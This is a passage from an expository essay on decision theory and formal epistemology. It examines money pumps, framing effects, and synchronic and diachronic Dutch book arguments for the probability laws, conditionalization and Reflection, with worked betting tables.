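If Maurice can defend his preferences this way, perhaps the professor can too. He could say that the full professorship is a different option when the alternative is contract B than when the alternative is contract C. Unless something limits such distinctions, anyone can explain away any circular preferences, so transitivity rules out nothing.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine this way of defending the axioms in Sen's examples and in the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. Someone with the Allais preferences might say that getting nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain. This would also protect her from Gustafsson's pump. In his decision tree, she can pay $1 at the start, or decline and end up paying $2 in fees, and either way she has the same chances of the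 same prizes. But if she minds losing a certain million, paying at the start leaves her with a 1 in 200 chance of that worse outcome. Declining removes that chance, and she may think this is worth the extra dollar.

John Broome and Gustafsson each proposed a rule to limit the redescription of outcomes. Under Broome's rule, we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Under Gustafsson's, we should treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

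The rules differ where rationality requires a preferential gap. Suppose it is irrational for Sartre's young man either to prefer one of his options, caring for his mother or fighting for his country, or to be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would treat the two options as the same outcome because no preference between them is permissible. Gustafsson's rule avoids this absurd result.

Gustafsson uses his rule to answer an objection about preferences that no choice could reveal. Suppose Maurice also says that he prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. His preferences are now circular, but no trader can offer him the choice between those two options, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative.

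According to Gustafsson, Maurice may care about being a coward but not care in itself about which alternative he turned down. So "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" should count as the same outcome as "staying at home and not being a coward". A trader can offer Maurice a choice between that outcome and mountaineering, for instance when nobody would think it cowardly to stay at home. The trader can then link the trades again, and can pump Maurice if he still prefers mountaineering in that choice.

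Gustafsson considers whether his rule leads to a contradiction. If rationality requires indifference between coffees that taste the same, then cups with one, two and three lumps would all be the same outcome, although the coffee drinker can tell one lump from three. He answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the cup with one lump tastes different from the cup with three, while the cup with two does not. This avoids the contradiction, but it means that even a difference she cannot taste directly can separate two outcomes.

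Both rules require a judgment about which preferences are permissible. David Hume held that no preference is unreasonable in itself unless it rests on a false judgment. Many decision theorists follow him and require only that preferences be consistent with one another, and a money pump seemed to offer a way to criticize the professor for inconsistency alone. But suppose the professor sincerely says he finds it humiliating to have turned down more money, so contract A is worse for him when he could have had C. Whether his preferences are circular then depends on whether he is allowed to care about this. We have to settle that before we can say whether the dean has sold him back the same contract, so we can't settle it by pointing to the $20 he pays.

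James Dreier suggests a more permissive approach, asking Maurice whether he really cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative. If he merely hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, they are irrational. This approach respects Maurice's own concerns, but it also makes the link between trades depend on them, so a professor with unusual enough concerns could never be money-pumped.

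### Two descriptions of one option

Maurice can point to a difference between two ways of staying at home, but in framing effects people's preferences change with the wording although the options stay the same. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had one chance in three of saving all 600 and two chances in three of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was one chance in three that nobody would die and two chances in three that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

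Different people read the two versions, so no one was shown to be inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

Imagine a health official who responds to both versions in the typical way and is in charge of the risky programme. A consultant describes the programmes in terms of lives saved, and she pays a small fee to switch to the safe one. The next day he describes them in terms of deaths, and she pays again to switch back. To exploit her this way, he must control the wording each time, and she must stop thinking about the old description when she hears the new one. The switch must also be reversible, and the two fees must come out of the same budget.

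The exploiter must not take advantage of the agent's ignorance either, as he would by selling her the same wine under two labels. But the official can work out as easily as he can that if 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 will die. Her mistake is therefore harder to excuse than the wine buyer's, unless she took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

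If she puts the two descriptions side by side, she may settle on one ranking and keep to it. The consultant then has nothing more to sell her. But some people may still feel drawn to both rankings. José Luis Bermúdez uses the example of Agamemnon, whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, and he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering her. Bermúdez argues that framing effects like this can be rational because each description brings out something that matters.

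It doesn't follow that Agamemnon can rationally rank one act both above and below another. Gustafsson's final outcomes cover everything the agent cares about, so a complete description of the sacrifice would mention both Artemis and the daughter, and Agamemnon would have to give it a single ranking. If he can't, he resembles Sartre's young man, who has strong reasons on both sides but no overall preference, and he hasn't yet contradicted himself. If he does rank the act, but ranks it differently depending on which description he has in mind, he resembles the accountant, and a trader would have to trade with him under each description. Even that wouldn't be enough, because no one can offer to reverse the sacrifice once he has made it.

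## Bets offered at one time

The accountant, the health official and the woman with the mugs can all say that something changed between one trade and the next. A bookmaker can rule out this reply by offering all his bets at once, so that the bettor has no time to learn anything or change her mind. But her loss may still appear only when we add the bets together, and the Dutch-book arguments for some, but not all, laws of probability depend on that addition.

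### What a single bet can enforce

Suppose a woman has credence 0.9 that it will either rain tomorrow or not. She will sell, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if this is true. It has to be true, so she loses 10 cents. If she has credence 1.1 in some statement, she will pay $1.10 for a bet that returns at most $1. If she has credence −0.1 in a statement, a $1 bet on it is worth −10 cents to her, so she will pay a bookmaker 10 cents to take the bet, and will owe him another $1 if the statement is true.

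Each of these losses comes from a single trade, so the exploiter doesn't have to link separate trades. The woman only has to be the person who both pays and gets paid, and money has to be worth the same to her both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Darrell Rowbottom's point that someone who sells a bet receives money at once and pays out later. If the bet on a certainty pays $1 in a year, a person who would rather have 90 cents now could sensibly sell it for that.

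The laws that a bookmaker can enforce with single bets rule out very little. If a statement could turn out either way, any credence in it from 0 to 1 is safe from a bookmaker who can make only one bet. These laws therefore allow someone to have credence 0.9 that it will rain tomorrow morning and credence 0.1 that it will rain at some point tomorrow.

### Three bets against additivity

Ana and Ben are among the candidates for a job that only one person can get. The woman has credence 0.3 that Ana will get it, 0.3 that Ben will, and 0.5 that one of them will. By the additivity law, the last number should be 0.6. The bookmaker sells her $1 bets on Ana and on Ben, and buys a $1 bet on "Ana or Ben" from her.

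| | Ana gets the job | Ben gets it | Someone else gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Ana, bought for 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Bet on Ben, bought for 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Bet on "Ana or Ben", sold for 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| All three | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

No single bet or pair of bets here is certain to lose. Any two of her credences are compatible with the laws of probability. For example, she could consistently have credences of 0.3 in Ana and 0.5 in "Ana or Ben" if her credence in Ben were 0.2. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that the bookmaker therefore needs all three bets. He needed only two for the weather because the remaining statement, that it would either rain or not, was certain, and a bet on a certainty is equivalent to cash.

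Bruno de Finetti's argument about conditional probability also combines several bets. Suppose the woman has credence 0.5 that Ana will apply and 0.2 that Ana will apply and get the job. Her credence that Ana will get the job if she applies should therefore be 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. But she will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if Ana gets the job and refunds the 60 cents if Ana doesn't apply. Two other bets together have the same payoffs. One pays $1 if Ana applies and gets the job, which the woman values at 20 cents, and the other pays 60 cents if Ana doesn't apply, which she values at 30 cents. The bookmaker sells her the conditional bet for 60 cents and buys the other two from her for 50 cents.

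### What coherence guarantees

If the woman's credence in "Ana or Ben" had been 0.6, every entry in the bottom row of the table would have been 0. By the converse Dutch book theorem, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability is also safe from a guaranteed loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* outlines the short proof. If we calculate with such credences, each bet at the agent's own price has an expected gain of 0. Expected gains can be added, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected gain of 0. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so there is no such set.

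The theorem gives the woman a reason to revise her credences. It also shows that combining bets isn't harmful in itself, since a bookmaker can combine a coherent agent's bets however he likes and still can't be sure of a profit.

An incoherent agent can also be exposed to a sure gain. If the bookmaker had taken the other side of all three bets on the job, the woman would have been certain to gain 10 cents. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book" and asks why it isn't just as good an argument for being incoherent. He answers that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A bookmaker can therefore give a coherent agent a sure gain too, by offering her better prices than her own. Both agents are open to sure gains, but only the incoherent one is open to sure losses.

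### Schick's objection

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the package principle in terms of prices: an agent who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. Frederic Schick had objected in 1986 that the value of several things together need not equal the sum of their separate values.

Suppose the woman rejects the principle. She pays 30 cents for the bet on Ana. That bet and a bet on Ben would together pay the same as a bet on "Ana or Ben", which she values at 50 cents. So she will then pay only 20 cents for the bet on Ben. She sells the bet on "Ana or Ben" for 50 cents and breaks even. Her credences are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, and she never puts two values on the same payoff.

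Schick made the same objection to money pumps. The professor may be willing to pay for any one of the dean's swaps but not for all of them together, since together they leave him where he started.

The objection also applies to bets offered at one time, because the value a person puts on two bets together may differ from the sum of their separate values. In Armendt's example, a man has $2, the bus costs $1 and a taxi costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows five, and he would make a similar bet on six. But he wouldn't make both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

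The money from one bet affects what the man can do with the money from the other. Hájek describes a different kind of interference, in which placing one bet affects the chances of winning another. In his example, a bettor may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour, he should be less confident that she is in a good mood.

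Hájek argues that ignoring cases like these would not save the argument, because the Dutch book theorem would then be false. An agent might violate the laws of probability only in her credences about Labour and his wife's mood, and then no permissible set of bets would guarantee her a loss.

The package principle is least plausible for infinitely many bets. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every natural number, and a man thinks that all the tickets have the same chance of winning. That chance can't be above 0, because enough tickets would then have a combined chance above 1. By his own credences, then, a bet that pays $1 if a particular ticket wins is worth nothing. But if he gives away one such bet on every ticket, he is certain to lose $1, because one ticket will win. Some philosophers conclude that he should not give all the tickets the same chance. They accept countable additivity,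 which extends the additivity law to infinitely many statements.

But Hájek cites a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne where the problem clearly lies in the package. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and God will expel Eve from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. For each piece, Eve does better to eat it, whatever she does about the others, but if she eats them all, she is expelled. She can reasonably want to eat each piece without wanting to eat them all. De Finetti rejected countable additivity, even though a Dutch book of this kind supports it.

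### Small stakes and utilities

De Finetti dealt with cases like the bus fare by keeping the stakes small. Suppose a man has $100 and the utility of his money is its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. He has coherent credences of 0.3 in Ana, 0.3 in Ben and 0.6 in "Ana or Ben". The table shows the most he would pay for each bet.

| The bet pays | On Ana | On Ben | On "Ana or Ben" |
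|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $25.59 | $25.59 | $53.31 |
| $1 | 29.95 cents | 29.95 cents | 59.94 cents |

Nothing is wrong with his credences, yet his prices depart from additivity by more than $2 when the stake is $100 and by less than a twentieth of a cent when it is $1. The woman with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 still loses 10 cents at a $1 stake, so diminishing utility can't explain her prices.

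Using small stakes has limits. Frank Ramsey had already noticed that people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", and even $1 can matter to someone who needs it for the bus. Small stakes also don't answer Schick, because they remove only one reason for valuing a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts and don't show that the woman must value the pair at that sum.

Armendt says the usual reason for valuing a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts is fear of compounded losses. Someone who is afraid of losing twice as much on two bets should also be afraid when the bookmaker doubles the stake on one, but the Dutch book argument already assumes that her price per dollar doesn't depend on the stake. He concludes that a critic who gives this reason is rejecting the whole idea of measuring belief by betting, rather than finding a gap in the argument. His reply works against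 that critic but not against one who gives no such reason, because the woman could pay the same price per dollar at every stake and still value the pair at 50 cents. Armendt also admits that his reply doesn't cover people who value a pair at more than the sum of its parts.

Another remedy is to pay the bets in units of utility instead of money. Utilities usually come from a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility with coherent credences. Hájek points out that this may make the Dutch book argument redundant, since the theorem is already an argument for the laws of probability. The theorem also doesn't clearly justify adding the values of separate bets. Armendt suspects that its axioms assume additivity in another form, and quotes Richard Jeffrey, who said of one of his own axioms, "The axiom is there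 because we need it".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen responded to the package problem in 2004 by considering only "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent credences are defective in simple agents, they are defective in everyone. The encyclopedia objects that a simple agent's loss comes from her credences and her preferences together, so the same credences might be harmless in someone who wants other things.

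### One choice instead of three bets

Pettigrew describes a way to defend additivity without the package principle in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018), a reply to Brian Hedden.

Hedden questions the usual rule for how incoherent agents should price bets. Cináed has credence 0.6 that it will rain and only 0.2 that it won't. Under the usual rule, a bet that pays £100 if it rains is worth £60 to him, so he should sell it for £65. But if he weights his net gain or loss in each outcome by his credence in that outcome, he gets 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, so he should refuse to sell. Hedden shows that some incoherent agents who follow this expected-utility rule are safe from every Dutch book.

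Pettigrew replies that they may still make a bad choice. In his example, retold here with a ball drawn from a bag, a woman has credence 0.7 in red and 0 in "white or blue", but 0.8 in "red or white" and 0 in blue. She must choose between two options.

| | Red | White | Blue | Expected utility by her credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option Y | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

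X is better whatever the colour, but she chooses Y. Only one choice is involved, so there is no package to add up.

Pettigrew proves that an agent is safe from such mistakes exactly when her credences are a coherent set multiplied by some number above 0 and no greater than 1. Her credences must therefore be additive, but she need not give certainties a credence of 1. For example, someone with credence 0.45 in rain and 0.45 in no rain makes the same choices as someone with 0.5 in each.

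To exclude her, Pettigrew returns to the single bet on a certainty. He has to defend the usual pricing rule for that case, because by Hedden's rule she would refuse to sell the bet for 90 cents. His defence compares Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that it will stay dry. Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain, and Esther has 0.99. Hedden's rule requires both to pay £99 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains, but surely Dima may refuse.

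The woman choosing between X and Y could avoid choosing Y in a way that Pettigrew doesn't discuss. Both options have a definite payoff for each colour, so she could use only her credences in red, white and blue. If none of these is negative and at least one is above 0, she will choose X, whatever her credence in "red or white". So Pettigrew has replaced the package principle with the assumption that she uses her credence in "red or white" whenever red and white would pay her the same. This assumption seems easier to accept, since a credence that never guides her choices is hardly a degree of belief in the sense these arguments need.

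### Turning down a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, describes an agent whose mistake is to refuse bets, rather than to accept something as in the earlier examples. He argues against imprecise credences, which cover a range instead of being a single number. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Many philosophers think that no exact number would be a reasonable credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and that your credence should instead be a range such as 10 to 80 per cent.

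Let H be the statement that the next object is toothpaste. Elga offers two bets, one immediately after the other.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet on H | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a precise credence in H accepts the bet against H if her credence is below 60 per cent and the bet on H if it is above 40, so she always accepts at least one. If her credence instead ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet is favourable at one end of the range and unfavourable at the other, so it seems she may refuse either. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks refusing both is irrational if she knows both offers are coming, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and doesn't change her opinion of H between the offers.

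Elga then argues that no plausible rule for imprecise credences avoids this result. She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, but she would then value a $100 bet on H at exactly $45, and the point of the range was to avoid such precision. Refusing the bet against H could narrow her credence to 60 to 80 per cent, but her opinion would change without any new evidence. She could plan to accept the bet on H if she refuses the other. Elga objects that when the bet on H arrives, its payoffs are the same whether or not she refused the earlier bet, and she cares only about the payoffs. This objection again assumes Decision-Tree Separability, so someone who rejects that principle can keep the plan.

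Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established what he claims for his principle about sequences of choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

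By using the cautious backward induction that Gustafsson attributes to the shopper, the woman can avoid missing the $5 by refusing both bets. If she refuses the bet against H, she may end up with the bet on H or with nothing. If she accepts it, she may end up with that bet alone or with a sure $5. Ending up with nothing is worse than getting $5, and neither result of accepting is worse than either result of refusing. She must therefore accept the bet against H, and may then accept or refuse the bet on H. Her credence stays imprecise, and she doesn't need a plan.

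She does need to know that the bet on H is coming. *Combining Bets* (2008), which uses the same two bets, observes that it may be reasonable to refuse either one but would be crazy to refuse both when someone offers them together. If she expects only one bet, she can reasonably refuse it, and by the time the other arrives she can no longer get the $5.

A missed gain therefore needs only some of the same links as a loss. Both payoffs must go to one person, since two people who each refuse one bet have not missed a sure gain. But the woman holds nothing after refusing the bets, so only her knowledge of the offers connects them. In a Dutch book, the person who accepts the bets keeps them. When the bookmaker asks for the bet on "Ana or Ben", she already holds the other two and can see that selling it would guarantee her a loss. The person making the offers also has a different motive, since a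 bookmaker profits from a Dutch book, while Elga would have to pay anyone who accepted both his bets.

### Accuracy instead of money

In 1998, James Joyce developed an idea of Roger Rosenkrantz's into an argument for the laws of probability that doesn't mention bets. He assumed that a credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, and to 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squares of these distances. The woman with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 could lower her score by changing them to 4/15, 4/15 and 8/15, which are coherent.

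| | Inaccuracy of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | Inaccuracy of 4/15, 4/15, 8/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben gets the job | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| Someone else gets it | 0.430 | 0.427 |

The new credences are more accurate whoever gets the job. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate, and that no coherent set has such an alternative. The second half is the counterpart of the converse Dutch book theorem, which shows that coherent credences cannot be Dutch-booked.

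The proof covers many measures besides the Brier score, but not all. Suppose we add up the distances without squaring them, and three candidates are equally likely to get the job. Credences of 1/3 in each have a total inaccuracy of 4/3, while credences of 0 in each have a total of 1, so the incoherent credences count as more accurate on this measure. Predd and colleagues exclude it by requiring that a coherent agent always expect her own credences to be more accurate than any others. Critics can ask why coherent agents should get this guarantee when the question is whether to be coherent.

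These arguments also add up accuracy across statements. If the woman lowers her credence that Ana will get the job from 0.3 to 4/15, that credence becomes less accurate if Ana gets it. Only her total accuracy across all three statements is certain to improve. By contrast, raising a credence in a certainty from 0.9 to 1 is an improvement on its own, just as a single bet was enough to exploit the credence of 0.9. Pettigrew showed in 2022 that the overall measure need not be a sum, but there must still be one measure for the whole set of credences. Someone who cares about the accuracy of each belief separately, and won't accept a less accurate credence about Ana in exchange for a more accurate one about Ben, has no reason to make the woman's change.

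## Bets spread over time

Simultaneous bets test an agent's credences only at one moment. Most philosophers who think credences should obey the laws of probability also accept a rule for revising them, called conditionalization. Under this rule, when an agent learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any statement H should equal her old credence in H given E. A Dutch-book argument for conditionalization requires a bookmaker who bets with the agent before she learns something and again afterwards.

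### The supporter and the semi-final

On Monday, a football supporter has credence 0.5 that her team will win Wednesday's semi-final, and credence 0.6 that it will win Saturday's final if it gets there. To avoid getting carried away, she plans to have a credence of only 0.4 that it will win the final once she hears that it has won the semi-final.

The bookmaker sells her two bets on Monday, at prices she considers fair. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the team wins the final, and he refunds the 60 cents if the team loses the semi-final. The other costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the team wins the semi-final. If it wins, he offers her 40 cents on Thursday for the bet on the final. By then this is her fair price, so she sells.

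| | Team loses semi-final | Team wins semi-final |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the final, bought for 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Bet on the semi-final, bought for 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bet on the final, sold back for 0.40 | no sale | +0.40 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She has lost 10 cents before anyone has played the final. The bet on the semi-final only spreads the loss across both outcomes, since without it she would lose 20 cents if her team won on Wednesday and nothing if it didn't. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general formula for the sure loss, which is the gap between the agent's conditional credence and her planned credence, multiplied by her credence in the evidence. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5. If she planned to raise her credence to 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

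Lewis (2010) explains in a 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?* that he wrote this argument in 1972 as a course handout. He thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 and credited him.

Conversely, if the supporter planned to keep her credence at 0.6 after a win, the bookmaker could gain nothing by coming back. On Monday he could already make any bet on the final that she would accept on Thursday, at the same price and with a refund if the team lost the semi-final. As Skyrms points out, this reduces the case to bets made at one time, which cannot guarantee a loss to someone with coherent credences.

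### What the bookmaker needs

If the bookmaker misses the Thursday meeting, the supporter still has both bets. She gains 50 cents if the team wins both matches, loses 50 if it wins only the semi-final, and loses 10 if it goes out on Wednesday. This is a fair gamble by her Monday credences. If he turns up only on Thursday, he buys a bet on the final from her for 40 cents, and again either of them may come out ahead. The loss is certain only if he trades with the same woman at both meetings.

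He also needs to know her plan on Monday so that he can choose which side of the bets to take and how large to make the bet on the semi-final. If he expects her to drop to 0.4 but she stays at 0.6, he has to pay 60 cents to get the bet back. She then gains 10 cents if the team wins the semi-final and loses 10 cents if it doesn't.

A supporter who has no plan and will make up her mind on Thursday is therefore safe from this book, even if she ends up at 0.4. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* stresses that merely adopting a new credence after learning something, by whatever method, exposes nobody to a sure loss. The exposure comes from a rule specified in advance. Skyrms agrees that Lewis's proof doesn't show that anyone must have such a rule. This limit is awkward, because having no rule hardly seems more rational than having a slightly pessimistic one.

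Finally, the bookmaker must hear the result of the semi-final but, like any exploiter, know nothing relevant that the supporter doesn't. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) adds two conditions on the evidence. The things the agent might learn must exclude one another and cover every possibility, and she must have no chance of being wrong about which one she has learned. A football result comes close to meeting both. Much of what people learn is vaguer, so *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes Lewis's proof as covering "certain natural learning scenarios".

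### Seeing him come back

A supporter who knows the bookmaker's plan can work out on Monday that buying his bets will cost her 10 cents. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, develops a point of Isaac Levi's and argues that she will therefore refuse them. Her refusal doesn't mean she has misreported her credences. Maher compares her to someone who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely but turns down an even bet on it because she would have to pay tax on her winnings. The later offer makes Monday's bets worth less to her, as the tax does with the bet on rain.

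If she isn't sure that the bookmaker will return, she may reasonably buy the bets, provided he makes them slightly better than fair. She loses money if he does return, but it isn't irrational to risk a loss for a likely gain. Maher observes that his neighbour could shoot him whenever he walks past the house, and this doesn't make it irrational to go for a walk.

Skyrms replies that Maher assumes, without saying why, that the bookmaker goes home if the bettor refuses. Suppose he will come back on Thursday anyway, like the dean who repeats his offers. If the team has won, he will offer her 40 cents for a $1 bet on the final, and she will accept. On Monday she thinks that bet would be worth 60 cents after a win, and a win is 50 per cent likely, so her expected loss from Thursday's sale is 10 cents. Refusing Monday's bets is therefore no better than accepting them. If the bookmaker adds a cent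 to every trade as a sweetener, accepting is better by 2 cents, because she makes two extra trades. She therefore buys the bets, knowing that she will lose 7 or 8 cents whatever happens.

She is in effect buying insurance against her own behaviour on Thursday. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* shows that she doesn't have to predict that behaviour correctly, as long as she believes that her choice on Monday won't affect Thursday's offer or her response to it. Monday's bets then improve her prospects by 2 cents whatever she does later.

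Skyrms argues that the bookmaker need not be bluffing about coming back on Thursday, even if the supporter has refused Monday's bets and his scheme has failed. If he started with the same credences as she did and conditionalized, he would then think the bet was worth 60 cents, and he could get it for 40. This makes his return credible, but he would be acting as an ordinary bettor, risking 40 cents on a football match because he thinks the odds are good. Anyone else whose credence was still 0.6 would make her the same offer.

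The supporter has other ways to avoid the loss. She could give a friend the key to her betting account until Sunday. Or she could buy both bets on Monday and refuse to sell on Thursday, which is what Rabinowicz says a resolute agent would do. She thinks this is fair on Monday, and still does on Thursday by her new credences, as long as the bookmaker offers no sweetener.

Rabinowicz takes such escapes to show that all these books catch only people who decide about each bet separately. *Safeguards of a disunified mind* concludes that anyone who wants to decide separately without risking exploitation had better satisfy the constraints. Levi holds that only books made at one time prove anything. Rabinowicz thinks books spread over time give the stronger argument, because anyone who can add can turn down a bad set of bets offered together, while deciding today what to do on Thursday is hard and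 sometimes impossible. He seems right about people, but his point concerns convenience, and Lewis's argument was supposed to show that a planned change of credence is irrational.

### Trusting what you will think

The same bets also work against people who merely predict how their credences will change. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used them to defend Reflection, a principle that requires your present credence in a statement to be *r* on the supposition that your future credence in it will be *r*. So if you think you are equally likely to have credence 0.6 or 0.2 tomorrow, your credence today should be 0.4.

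The supporter violates this principle. On Thursday, her credence that her team will win the final will be 0.4 if and only if the team has reached it. But her current credence that the team will win, given that it reaches the final, is 0.6. The bookmaker can sell her Monday's bets with "on Thursday your credence in winning the final will be 0.4" in place of "the team will win the semi-final", and she loses 10 cents as before.

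Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, prove a general version. Given the credences an agent may have later, his present credences keep him safe from exploitation exactly when they are a weighted average of the later ones. One of their examples, retold here with a coloured ball, shows that it isn't enough for each present credence to lie between the lowest and highest he might have later.

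A man will learn tomorrow whether a ball in a box is blue. If it isn't, he will have credence 0.9 that it is red and 0.1 that it is white. Today he has credence 0.1 in red, 0 in white and 0.9 in blue. Today's credences are not a weighted average of his possible credences tomorrow, because any such average that gives red some credence gives white a ninth as much. A bookmaker offers him a bet that pays him $1 if the ball is red and costs him $9 if it is white. Today he thinks the bet is worth 10 cents, so he buys it for 5 cents. Tomorrow, whatever he learns, he will think it is worth nothing and give it back for free, losing the 5 cents he paid.

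Reflection nevertheless looks wrong in many cases. Maher's example is someone who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. Reflection requires her to be confident now that she could drive safely after ten drinks. In Christensen's example, a drug would convince you that you could fly by flapping your arms. If you know you will take it, Reflection requires you to believe this already. William Talbott's case involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti and know that in a year you will have forgotten this evening and will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires you to lower your credence that you are having spaghetti tonight to 0.1, but forgetting later is no reason to do so now.

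Maher also shows that Reflection would sometimes require people to take mind-altering drugs. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. You have no idea how the coin will land, so you decline. A harmless pill would make you certain of heads or certain of tails, and you can't tell which. By Reflection, you should now expect your later certainty to be correct, so you should take the pill and collect the dollar, even though the pill would only make you bet at random.

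Yet each of these sensible people is open to a sure loss. Maher constructs a Dutch book against the drinker, assuming that she is 50 per cent likely to have the ten drinks.

| | Doesn't drink | Drinks, could drive safely | Drinks, couldn't drive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet made while sober | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Bet made while drunk | no bet | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The woman makes only one bet on each occasion, so her loss doesn't depend on the package principle. When sober, she thinks her bet is worth half a unit on average, and when drunk, she is certain that her bet will win. The two bets are linked because she has to settle both.

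### A couple with one bank account

Christensen drew a more general lesson in a 1991 paper, *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs*. Suppose a wife has credence 0.6 that a team will win the final and her husband has credence 0.4. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on the team for 60 cents and buys the same bet from her husband for 40 cents. If they have a joint account, they are 20 cents poorer whoever wins. But nobody would call the couple irrational for disagreeing about football.

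The supporter's earlier and later selves are in the same position as the couple. The earlier self has credence 0.6 given a win on Wednesday, the later self has credence 0.4 after that win, and they share an account. Christensen concludes that beliefs held at different times don't have to fit together any more than the beliefs of two people do. We can criticize someone who believes a statement and its negation at once, but not someone who believes the statement on Monday and its negation on Thursday.

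The shared account can't be the reason for treating one person differently from the couple, because the couple have one too. If sharing an account were what made disagreement irrational, the couple could make theirs rational by opening separate accounts. Hellman and Pintér also reach different results for one agent and for several. For one agent, they conclude that the credences safe from a money pump are the only proper starting point. For several, the credences are safe only if they could all have come from a single starting point. This condition can be understood in several senses, and Hellman and Pintér leave the choice to the modeller.

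Memory and responsibility are more promising reasons. The supporter on Thursday remembers Monday's evidence and can build on Monday's opinion, while the husband may never have asked his wife what she thinks or why. Briggs argues that people need some coherence over time to reason and plan, so if a person manages her beliefs well, her earlier and later beliefs will fit together better than those of two strangers. She can still change her mind, because this coherence excludes only policies for revising beliefs that lead to changes she can't now support.

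In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden accepts Christensen's comparison and treats one person's time-slices like different people in both belief and choice. One of his reasons is that in some puzzle cases it is unclear whether a later person is the same as an earlier one. If rational belief depended on the answer, we would have to solve those puzzles before we could say what someone ought to believe. He therefore rejects conditionalization and Reflection as requirements.

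Hedden can still criticize the gloomy supporter. In his view, her credences on Thursday should fit all the evidence she has on Thursday, and if that evidence supports 0.6, then 0.4 is a mistake whatever she thought on Monday. This works as long as the evidence supports exactly one credence. If it permits anything from 0.4 to 0.6, she could move from one permissible credence to another for no reason without violating any requirement he accepts. Someone who deliberately forgets inconvenient evidence every night also seems to escape criticism on his theory, since each morning her beliefs fit the evidence she has left. *A Reply to the Synchronist* argues against Hedden that some requirements do apply over time. It starts from the fact that we ordinarily criticize people for how they form and reconsider their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they have at one moment.

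The couple may not be a good model for Lewis's book for a simpler reason. On Monday, the supporter has a conditional credence of 0.6 but plans to adopt 0.4. If the bookmaker asked her that day to sell the bet on the final for 40 cents, with the sale to take effect only after a win, she would refuse. So she plans to accept a price that she already considers too low, which is a conflict within one person at one time. The wife has no plan for her husband's credences and can at most predict them, as the drinker predicts her own.

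### Incoherence and self-doubt

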